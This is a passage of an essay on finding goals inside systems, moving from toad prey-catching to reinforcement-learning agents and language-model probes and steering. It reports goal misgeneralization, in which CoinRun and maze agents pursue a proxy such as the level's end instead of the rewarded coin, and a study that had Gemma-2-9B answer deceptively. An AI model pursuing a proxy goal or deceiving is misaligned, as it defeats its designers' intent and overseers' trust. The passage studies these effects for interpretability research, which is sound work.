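The comparison between the two actions matters because the rat is equally hungry, tired and alert when it chooses between them. A test of general satiety has no such control. Niv (2007), in *Cost Benefit Tonic Phasic*, separates motivational effects specific to one outcome from those that change how vigorously an animal responds in general. A toad that hunts less after a meal may be showing only the general effect. Its reduced hunting does not establish that it values prey less, since a mousetrap whose spring slackened as its bin filled would also catch fewer mice.

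Hunger can also act through a cue without the animal considering the result of its action. Dickinson and Balleine argue that hunger and thirst control actions through two processes, one of which depends on cues that the animal associates with food. Such cues largely control a rat's visits to its food tray, and hunger affects these visits more directly than it affects lever-pressing. A toad turning towards a worm is more like a rat visiting the tray than one pressing the lever.

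The recordings from sated toads can't distinguish between these possibilities. A suitable experiment would need two foods that toads can tell apart by sight, such as mealworms and woodlice. After the toads had hunted both, the experimenter would place mealworms in their mouths and then make the toads mildly ill. Once they had recovered, the experimenter would show them both foods behind glass. If the toads turned towards mealworms less often than before, but towards woodlice just as often, they would have linked the sight of a mealworm to the changed value of eating one.

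This procedure lowers the value of mealworms without punishing the toad for snapping. The toads that learned to refuse bees, by contrast, were stung just after they snapped, which may have directly weakened the link between seeing a bee and snapping. They could have learned to leave bees alone without forming any expectation of what eating one would be like.

An experimenter should also let the toads taste mealworms again before the test. In several experiments, rats that had become ill after drinking sugar solution kept working for it until they tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla's later results cast doubt on whether this step is always necessary, but without it a toad might fail the test only because it had not yet found mealworms unpleasant.

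Long practice could also produce a misleading failure. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, rats reduce their responses to a devalued outcome after moderate training but not after extensive training. An adult toad has caught worms for years, so it might once have hunted to get food and now hunt out of habit.

Toads prefer wormlike shapes before they have ever hunted, so their first snap cannot depend on having learned what a worm tastes like. That snap is not goal-directed by the learning theorists' criterion unless toads inherit some representation of food along with the preference. Later snaps could become goal-directed, and testing toads after ten meals and again after several hundred would show whether they do.

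Even a selective drop in turning would meet only half of the criterion. The toad might expect a mealworm when it sees one without grasping that its own movement gets it the mealworm. To test this, an experimenter could show a toad a moving dummy and give it a worm only if it kept still. If the toad learned to keep still, it would be sensitive to what its turning achieves, but if it went on turning, it would be responding to the dummy regardless of the result.

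### What brings the hunt to an end

The third test separates getting food from losing sight of the prey, two events that usually happen together in the wild. If a toad swallows a worm and then stops hunting, either event could be the reason.

A cardboard dummy stays in view and never provides food, so it can help show whether a toad stops turning because the sight has become familiar or because its attempts have failed. Toads took most of an hour to habituate to a dummy, and a different pattern could start them turning again, even though no food had ever arrived. This suggests that they stop because the sight has become familiar. A toad that kept track of its success would presumably have given up sooner, and might have been wary of the next dummy.

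The result is weaker than it looks, though, because glass kept the toad from getting the cardboard into its mouth and learning that it was inedible. To the toad, an hour of turning might resemble an hour near prey that kept moving out of reach. Dummies that toads could catch and taste would give a fairer test.

A toad that has eaten its fill ignores worms still crawling in front of it, so a hunt can end while the cue is still present. In McFarland's terms, this is some evidence that the toad is at least goal-achieving.

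But eating fills the stomach, supplies energy and exercises the muscles used in snapping and swallowing. Suppose a toad usually stops after 10 worms, and an experimenter gives it worms with half the usual energy. If energy ends the hunt, the toad should go on to about 20. If a full stomach ends it, the toad should still stop at 10. Toads might need several days to adjust, so the experimenter would have to measure their intake over more than one meal.

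### Prey that disappears

If prey suddenly disappears, a toad may still snap at the place where it was. On Nagel's account, this could be persistence despite a disturbance, but the snap has at least two simpler explanations.

If the prey disappears after the snap has begun, the toad has no time to change course, as with the frog's strike, so finishing the snap is not evidence of persistence. If the prey disappears earlier, the toad's brain must keep some trace of it for a short time, since the toad can still snap. But even a doorbell that keeps ringing for a second after the button is released stores a trace of the press, and the toad's trace may record only that something preylike was at a certain place.

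A toad that searched nearby after an empty snap, with nothing in view, would give better evidence of persistence. So would a toad that learned to tell two kinds of disappearance apart. An experimenter could let worms vanish through either of two identical holes and bring them back only through the left one. If the toad learned to wait by the left hole, its persistence would depend on whether prey was likely to return. The experimenter would still have to repeat the test with inedible dummies to see whether food made any difference.

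A toad that gave up at once could still have had a goal. Okasha points out that people often drop or replace a goal when something gets in their way, and their actions were still goal-directed.

### Four answers

These results leave four possible answers to the question of what the toad's goal is. Two of the proposed experiments would help to choose among them. One would make mealworms lose their value while woodlice keep theirs, and the other would halve the usual energy in each worm.

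| Where is the goal? | Mealworms lose their value | Worms contain half the energy |
|---|---|---|
| At the detector | The toad hunts both foods as before | It stops at the usual number |
| In the systems that register need | It hunts both foods as before | It eats more |
| In the whole loop | It hunts fewer mealworms | It eats more |
| Nowhere, because the responses are only triggered | It hunts both foods as before | It stops at the usual number |

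**The detector.** The best argument for this answer comes from an example by the philosopher Larry Wright, which Okasha discusses. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of the day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, because they follow artificial light, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that a goal and a function can differ in this way. By the same reasoning, the toad's goal would be wormlike movement and feeding would be only the function, since the toad follows cardboard even when it doesn't lead to food.

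The main objection is that eating affects the pursuit. If the toad's goal were contact with wormlike objects, a full stomach should make no difference. A defender could reply that the toad has this goal only while it is hungry. But as the table shows, that reply makes the same predictions as the no-goal answer, so the word "goal" adds nothing to the description of a trigger that works only when the toad is hungry. Philosophers also dispute whether the neuron's firing means "worm", "food" or "small, long, moving thing", but settling that would not tell us what the toad pursues.

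**The systems that register need.** Hunger affects how readily a toad responds to many different objects, which makes sense if the toad is trying to correct a shortage and treats prey as a means of doing so. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, count nourishing the body's tissues adequately among an organism's survival goals. This goal also explains why a toad can be mistaken about cardboard, which does not nourish its tissues.

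However, a signal that energy is low does not determine what to do about it. The same signal could make one animal hunt and another lie still to save energy, so it can't organise a hunt without the tectum and the striatum. Another problem is that toads ignore prey in spring, even when their stomachs are empty. The season may silence the systems that register need, or it may leave them active and block their effect. Recordings from the tectum can't show which of these happens, so the obvious next step would be to record from the toad's hypothalamus before and after the mating season.

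A thermostat keeps a room warm only through its thermometer, switch and heater together, so we wouldn't look for its aim in the thermometer alone. A toad's detectors, forebrain, stomach and muscles might likewise have a goal only as a system, which would explain why damage to the striatum, a full stomach and the wrong season can each stop a hunt.

But this answer fits almost any result, because a defender can say that any part an experimenter damages was part of the loop. It also fits a marble in a bowl, which reaches the same end state from many starting points because of the bowl, the marble and gravity together. The answer becomes testable only if it names the quantity that the loop keeps steady. If that quantity is energy, toads should make up for less nutritious worms by eating more of them. If they don't, the defender must name another quantity or abandon the answer.

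The strongest argument that the toad has no goal is that we can explain much of its hunt without mentioning food. Each sight of the prey releases the next movement, a fence shifts the turn to one side, a brief trace of the prey accounts for the empty snap, and hunger makes the whole sequence easier or harder to trigger. The no-goal view also makes the risky prediction that toads will fail both the test with devalued mealworms and the test in which they must keep still to get a worm.

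However, behavior that a cue triggers can still have a goal. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which rats chose their response according to the cue in front of them, but also responded less when the response's outcome had lost its value. A toad could need the sight of a worm to start hunting and still be hunting for food. The no-goal answer is the simplest account of what toads do with cardboard, but it is strong partly because physiologists have varied the cue in great detail and the outcome hardly at all.

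## Goal detectors in networks trained to play games

Researchers who study networks that play video games can easily vary both the cue and the outcome. They can move, hide or replace the prize, repeat the game thousands of times, and record from every unit as the network plays. They can also change only one unit's activity, which an electrode in a toad's tectum cannot do.

### From an image to an action

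Most of the networks in this section take a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the game and pass it through a series of layers. Each early layer has multiple channels, which are grids of numbers called activations. Each grid forms a rough map of the picture, so a channel that responds to coins has high activations where there are coins. Later layers combine the channels into two outputs, a policy and a value estimate. The policy gives a probability for each possible action, such as moving right or jumping, and the program samples the next action from these probabilities. The value estimate is a single number, a prediction of how much reward is still to come.

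Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and each step of delay makes it worth 0.1 per cent less. If the network is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the correct value estimate is 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9. During training, an algorithm makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the estimate predicted and less likely if they turn out worse. After training, the estimate does not affect which action the network takes.

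The actor is the part of the network that produces the policy, and the critic is the part that produces the value estimate. They often share their early layers, so a unit that detects coins could affect the actor, the critic, both or neither.

### Running past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward, of 10 points. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's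 abilities carry over to the new setting but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one it was trained for.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the number it collects is a poor measure of whether it seeks them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

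Armstrong and colleagues also gave an agent further training to seek the coin, after a person had chosen between two descriptions of what the reward might be for. In the same level, this agent turned back and collected the coin. It got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels overall. The training method is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the paper's claims about it. But the two agents' behaviour at the wall shows a way to tell whether an agent seeks coins, since one that does should go back for a coin it has passed.

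Although the original agents failed, such networks can learn to collect coins when the coin's position varies in training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ran past the coin much less often if its position was random in just 2 per cent of their training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins from anywhere in a level. In both cases, an agent that only ran to the end would sometimes have missed the coin in training.

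### The wall and the direction

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be heading for the wall there or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so the actor had learned to move right.

The researchers compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the agent ran on through it.

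The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its critic responded to the wall and its actor moved right. Anyone who had relied on the critic to identify the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The critic is an obvious place to look for a goal because it estimates how good the situation is.

It is also debatable whether moving right is a goal. The agent gets round obstacles to do it, which counts in favour, but it never reaches a point at which it has finished. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. It compares two explanations of a path τ:

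*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | R) η(R)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | d) η(d)

The first line is a sum over every reward R that the system might be pursuing. Each term is the probability that a system pursuing R would take this path, multiplied by how plausible R was to begin with, η(R). The second line is the same kind of sum over every "device" d, a fixed rule that turns what the system senses into a move. If the first sum is larger, the path counts as goal-directed.

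The researchers tried the test on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the prize's former location, and a probability of about 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The test therefore distinguishes a system that goes efficiently to the wrong place from one that is lost.

The researchers did not calculate these totals for the CoinRun agents, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The result also depends on which devices the second line includes. In the grid, a device could sense only the kind of square in front of it. In CoinRun, a device that moved right and jumped whenever an obstacle came near might explain much of an agent's behavior, so it is unclear which total would be larger.

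Two of the group's other experiments show how a trained agent can follow a cue away from the reward. In one, agents earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so agents needed every key to score the most points. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before they opened the last chests. Like toads misled by cardboard, some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys they were carrying.

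In the other experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Someone who had found a line detector in such a network might have predicted that the agent would choose the red line.

### Coin features in another network

These results don't show what is inside a CoinRun network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the inside of one, though not one of Langosco's. Their network had fewer layers than Langosco's, had trained for about ten times as long, and played the original version of the game, in which the coin also lies at the end of the level. It failed only about one level in 200.

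Hilton and colleagues compressed the 32 channels of one layer into a few combinations, which they call features. One feature responded strongly to coins and also responded to a white square in the corner of the picture, which showed that the agent was running right at full speed. To measure how much each feature contributed to the value estimate, they raised the layer's activations from zero to their actual level in ten steps and added up each feature's effect on the estimate across the steps. Coins usually made a positive contribution and enemies a negative one.

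The feature could also respond to something other than a coin. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, once raised the estimated chance of success from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. The rise was too brief to affect what the agent did.

The method has a particular weakness with coins because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the critic can divide the credit between them in many ways. In Hilton and colleagues' example, the estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the wall, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Both would give the same estimate in ordinary levels, but the coin would seem three times as important in the second case.

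A feature's contribution to the value estimate also doesn't show whether the feature affects action. The researchers tested whether two other features did by editing the network's connections so that later layers no longer received them. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels.

| Version of the network | Levels failed because of buzzsaws | Levels failed because of enemies moving left |
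|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% |

Each edit made the agent worse at avoiding one hazard and hardly affected how it dealt with the other, so these features drive its actions. But they aren't the network's only means of detecting the hazards. When the researchers left the network intact and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. Removing the buzzsaw feature had only about two-fifths of that effect.

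Hilton and colleagues report no such edit for the coin feature, but Langosco's group ran the published network on levels with moved coins. Like the group's own agents, the network ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. So a network can have a feature that detects coins and raises its value estimate, and still not seek coins. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the squares that show the agent's speed. The feature may also respond less to a coin that isn't beside a wall. If so, it is less of a coin detector than it seemed, which is another reason not to infer the network's goal from it.

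### A neuron that fires inside goals

Some researchers have used the word "goal" to name a single unit. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, a DeepMind study, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to learn from others in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world contains coloured spheres, known as goals, and the agent has to visit them in a repeating order that it doesn't know at the start. With five spheres there are 24 such orders, and the game rewards only one and its reverse, so a random guess is right one time in 12. The agent gets one point for entering a sphere in the right order and loses one for entering a wrong sphere. It scores higher if it follows an expert player that knows the order and remembers the route after the expert disappears.

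Unlike the CoinRun networks, this one has a memory. The researchers looked for memory units whose activity varied a lot during a game, and found one that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active until the agent leaves. They call it a goal neuron. Its firing doesn't depend on the expert or on whether the agent has just gained or lost a point.

The name "goal detector" comes from the game, much as "prey" in "prey detector" comes from the toad's behaviour. The neuron detects that the agent is inside one of the spheres that the designers call goals. It fires when the agent arrives, so it doesn't indicate which sphere the agent will visit next. It also fires just as readily in a sphere that loses the agent a point. The recordings are correlational, so they do not show that the neuron's activity affects where the agent goes.

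The agent's behavior after a bad demonstration is more informative. When the expert visited the spheres in the wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating the wrong route, even though it receives its own rewards as an input and can remember them. This resembles an outcome devaluation test, which the agent failed. The researchers attribute the failure to its training, in which nearly every expert followed the correct order. The agent seems to have learned to reproduce what the expert did, even when this lowers its score.

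"What the expert did" is ambiguous. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the published version of the study, acknowledges that the agent may remember either a path through space or an order of spheres. It suggests moving the spheres when the expert disappears. An agent that remembered the path would go to the spheres' old positions, while one that remembered the order would go to their new ones. The goal neuron could not show which the agent remembered, because it responds to every sphere in the same way.

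### A maze with two destinations

The most thorough search for a goal inside a game-playing network used a game in which the network controls a mouse in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained networks with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the network found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but position still influenced the network's behavior until the region was quite large.

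*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these networks, which has 3.5 million adjustable connection strengths and 15 layers of channels. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right corner.

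To find out what made the difference, the researchers collected 5,239 runs in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner parted at some square. They call this the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the runs, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time:

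- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese

In a maze, cheese can be close in a straight line but a long walk away because of a wall. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. The network therefore seems to respond to both the straight-line distance and the length of the path.

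Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which. The evidence also fits a single rule. Suppose the corner always attracts the agent with a strength of 4, and cheese attracts it with a strength of 10 minus the number of squares between them. The agent will go to cheese less than 6 squares away and otherwise to the corner, although nothing in the rule switches between goals. An observer would see two goals, just as an observer of the toad at the fence might see a plan, although Ingle explains the toad's behavior using only competing activity on a map.

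### Eleven channels for cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids while moving the cheese and found 11 channels whose activity follows it. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive activations appears at the cheese's corresponding position on the grid.

They then tested whether this activity affects the agent's behavior. They paused the network's calculation partway, replaced the activity in the 11 channels with the activity of the same channels in a different maze, and let the calculation finish. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change the agent's behavior only when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze.

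Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese had been elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when it had been in the same place. The changes when the cheese had been in the same place show that the channels also carry some other information. The 60 per cent of cases in the first condition where the action stayed the same are not all failures, because the new position may often not require a different first step.

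In another experiment, the researchers changed one activation out of 32,768, setting a point in channel 55 to +5.5 as though there were cheese at the matching place in the maze. The agent often went to that region and ignored the real cheese. Stimulating one spot in the toad's tectum has a similar effect, but the edit to the network is far more precise.

However, the edit often failed. To measure how well it worked, the researchers removed the cheese and aimed the agent at each square of the maze in turn. They scored each route by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path from the start. A two-step route with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

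In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates. If every step of a 20-step route had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete the route without a wrong move less than once in a thousand attempts, although it could make a mistake and still arrive. The edits worked worst for squares far from the agent's usual path to the corner, and less well in larger mazes.

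Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways that don't rely on the 11 channels, as Hilton's network did with buzzsaws. Finding one detector therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

### Hiding the cheese or wanting it less

The researchers also tried to weaken the agent's pursuit of cheese. For a given maze, they recorded the whole layer's activations with the cheese present and again without it, with the agent at its starting square both times. They call the difference the cheese vector. As the agent moved through the maze, they changed the layer's activations *A* to

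*A*′ = *A* + α(*A*_cheese − *A*_no cheese).

With α = −1, which subtracts the vector, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The formula suggests that the subtraction hides the cheese from the later layers, which is a simpler explanation than a reduced desire for cheese. At the starting square, *A* is the same as *A*_cheese, so subtracting the vector leaves exactly *A*_no cheese, which is what the later layers would receive if there were no cheese in the maze. At other squares the match is only approximate, but Mini and colleagues report that the subtraction often has the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese.

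Adding the vector with α = +1 had no effect on the probability of turning towards the cheese. It should have raised that probability if the vector controlled the strength of the network's goal of reaching the cheese. A second vector, for the top right corner, showed the opposite pattern. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

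These experiments show that the 11 channels help determine where the agent goes, and that an experimenter can use them to redirect it. This is better evidence of a readout than physiologists have for T5.2 neurons. But the edits work by making cheese seem to appear, move or vanish. The edited agent sometimes ignores the place the edit marks, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores real cheese. So the choice between the cheese and the corner must depend on more than these channels.

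### Targets, plans and preferences

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, and "goal" can mean several things. A network may represent a target, which is the place it is heading for, or a plan, which is the sequence of moves that will take it there. It may also have a preference, which determines which of two available outcomes it pursues. Testing for each of these requires a different experiment.

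| What the network may have | What would be evidence for it | What the maze experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| A target | The agent changes direction when researchers alter a represented location | Edits to the cheese channels often redirected the agent |
| A plan | Researchers can read several future moves from the network's activity, and the agent's route changes when they alter them | The edits did not test this |
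| A preference | The agent's choice changes although it still perceives both outcomes | Subtracting the cheese vector mostly hid the cheese, so it was not a clear test |

The puzzle game Sokoban is better suited to studying plans. The player has to move boxes onto marked squares and can push them but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues (2025) and, separately, Taufeeque and colleagues decoded plans from the internal activity of networks trained on this game and altered those plans.

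A plan is better evidence of a goal than a detector is, because it concerns what the agent will do and not just what is in view, but it still doesn't identify the goal. A network that plans to push a box to the left may be aiming to get that box onto a marked square, to clear a path for another box, or to repeat a pattern of moves that usually earned reward in training. Altering the plan changes the push in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Researchers would have to alter the level so that the push no longer served one of these purposes, and see whether the network still planned it.

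Preferences are harder to test in networks like the maze solver, because the learning theorists' usual method does not work. A rat that became ill after eating a food can remember this when it next has a choice. The maze network has no memory from one picture to the next, and its connections stay fixed after training, so it would behave exactly as before if cheese began to reduce its score. An experimenter could resume training with a penalty for cheese, but this would change the network's connections, and any change in behaviour might come from a new habit of avoiding cheese. The DeepMind agent is better suited to this test, since losing a point can change its behaviour within the same game.

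## Recognising and acting in language models

The maze network can't learn during a game that cheese has lost its value, but a language model can learn this from a sentence. Language models are harder to study in other respects, because they can recognise almost anything people write about, and most of what a model recognises in a text doesn't affect what it does next.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer of the network updates. The final layer turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. Researchers read hidden states to find out what a model recognises, and change them to find out what controls its behaviour.

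### Probes, features and steering

To build a probe for positive reviews, researchers collect a model's hidden states for reviews that people have labelled positive or negative, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights define a direction, and a review scores highly if its hidden state lies far along it. Researchers often measure a probe's accuracy by the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one.

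A probe finds only what researchers already have labels for. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and the activity for one concept may be spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state *h* from a much longer list of activations, most of which are zero for any given token:

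*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here *a*₁ is the activation of the first feature, *d*₁ is that feature's direction, and *b* is a constant. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, so the name describes what the feature detects.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction *w* to the hidden state as the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

Steering has no effect if its strength, α, is too small, and it makes the model write nonsense if α is too large. Researchers can use the same direction to probe a model or to steer it, but a direction that detects honesty may not control honesty.

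### Readable but unused

A probe's success may depend more on the probe than on the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this by training the probe on words with random labels. If it learns those just as easily, it is probably memorising.

Even a sound probe may detect something the model does not use. If someone asks a model for 7 × 8 in British spelling, a probe could probably detect the spelling, but the answer is 56 either way. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who showed that probes can be highly accurate for properties a model does not need for its task. It also cites Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed the information a probe had found to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

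A probe can also give weight to numbers that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose one number in the hidden state is *c* + *n*, where *c* is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and *n* reflects the review's length. Another number is just *n*. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to get *c*, so it gives the two numbers equal weight, although the second contains no information about whether the review is positive. Steering along the probe's direction would change the model's record of the review's length as much as the first number. If length is unrelated to opinion, the average difference between positive and negative reviews lies entirely in the first number, so that difference would be a better direction for steering.

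Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a series of directions, ranging from one adjusted for such shared variation, as a good probe is, to the plain difference between the averages. A stronger push has larger effects overall, so they chose strengths at which each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

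In all three models, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best for steering it. Directions closer to the difference between averages steered better. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model showed the same pattern in 59 of 60 cases. The exact position of the best steering direction was less stable, and for sentiment it depended on the layer and the texts.

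Removing features gives a more direct test of whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave the model Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They took an existing probe for truth and ranked the model's sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe, then by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's answer. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

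Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap was smaller, at 12 against 9 per cent. The shared features were also bound to do fairly well, because the researchers had picked them partly for their influence on the answer. Still, many of the features the probe relied on most had little effect on the model's answers.

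In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the answers became no more accurate. Removing the features changed which word the model produced, but it did not make the model more honest or give it a different aim.

A model's answer can also fail to reflect information the model encodes, even when the question calls for it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe's output with a model's yes-or-no answers to pairs of questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking. It argues that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their answers.

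### Input features and output features

Some features mainly detect what is in the text, while others mainly affect what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored each feature separately for each role. They first passed the feature's direction straight to the model's final step, which converts hidden states into predictions, and listed the 20 tokens most closely associated with the feature.

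The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. The output score comes from boosting the feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and measuring how much this raises the probability and rank of the listed tokens.

Two features from the smaller model show the difference. One, in an early layer, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Boosting it moderately had no useful effect, and boosting it strongly made the model write "school" over and over. The strong boost seems to have acted like adding "primary" to the input, much as editing one channel acted like adding cheese to the maze. The other feature, in a late layer, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Boosting it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was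 a mess.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both. One that did is associated with the word "contact", but boosting it made the model write about "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

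A feature can detect something and still have an input score of zero, because the score measures only whether the words that activate the feature match the words it is associated with. It would miss a feature that responds to "comb" and promotes "hair". The separation between detecting and acting therefore comes partly from how the researchers defined the scores. The practical conclusion still holds, because anyone who judged the "primary" feature by what activates it would have thought it a good way to control the model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing features only by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to steer that behaviour.

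### Scoring detection and steering separately

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader comparison by scoring the same directions on both tasks. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, another language model wrote 144 example texts for training and about 72 for testing detection. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only matched words.

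To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the model respond to ten ordinary instructions per concept while they pushed its hidden states towards the concept. They used five of the instructions to choose how strongly to push and the other five to measure the result. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero.

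| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first two methods detect concepts about equally well and steer by the same formula, yet one scores more than twice as high on steering. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features that detected the concept better raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering was slightly worse.

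However, the third method, which Wu and colleagues designed, trains one direction for both detection and control. It detected almost as well as the best detector and steered better than every other method that uses a single direction. A good detector may also control behaviour, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that it does.

Researchers still disagree about how well sparse autoencoders steer language models. Arad and colleagues obtained steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of the larger model after removing features with low output scores, against 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. But their scores without this filter were 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, so removing features presumably also removed the hardest concepts from the average. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that sparse autoencoders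 can outperform simple baselines. If so, researchers can steer with some of these features, but would still have to test each one to find out which work.

Hase and colleagues (2023) found an earlier version of this gap when they studied how to change the facts a model has learned. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they used causal tracing, which scrambles part of a question, restores the original hidden state at one layer, and checks whether the right answer returns. If it does, the fact seems to be located near that layer. But the tracing results gave no insight into which layer was best to edit when replacing an old fact with a new one. In one variant of the task, tracing results did relate to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

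Causal tracing intervenes on the model, so its failure is more surprising than a probe's. It may fail because it identifies a place where the right information is enough to restore an answer, while an edit can work anywhere it can override the information before the model answers.

### Declining to answer

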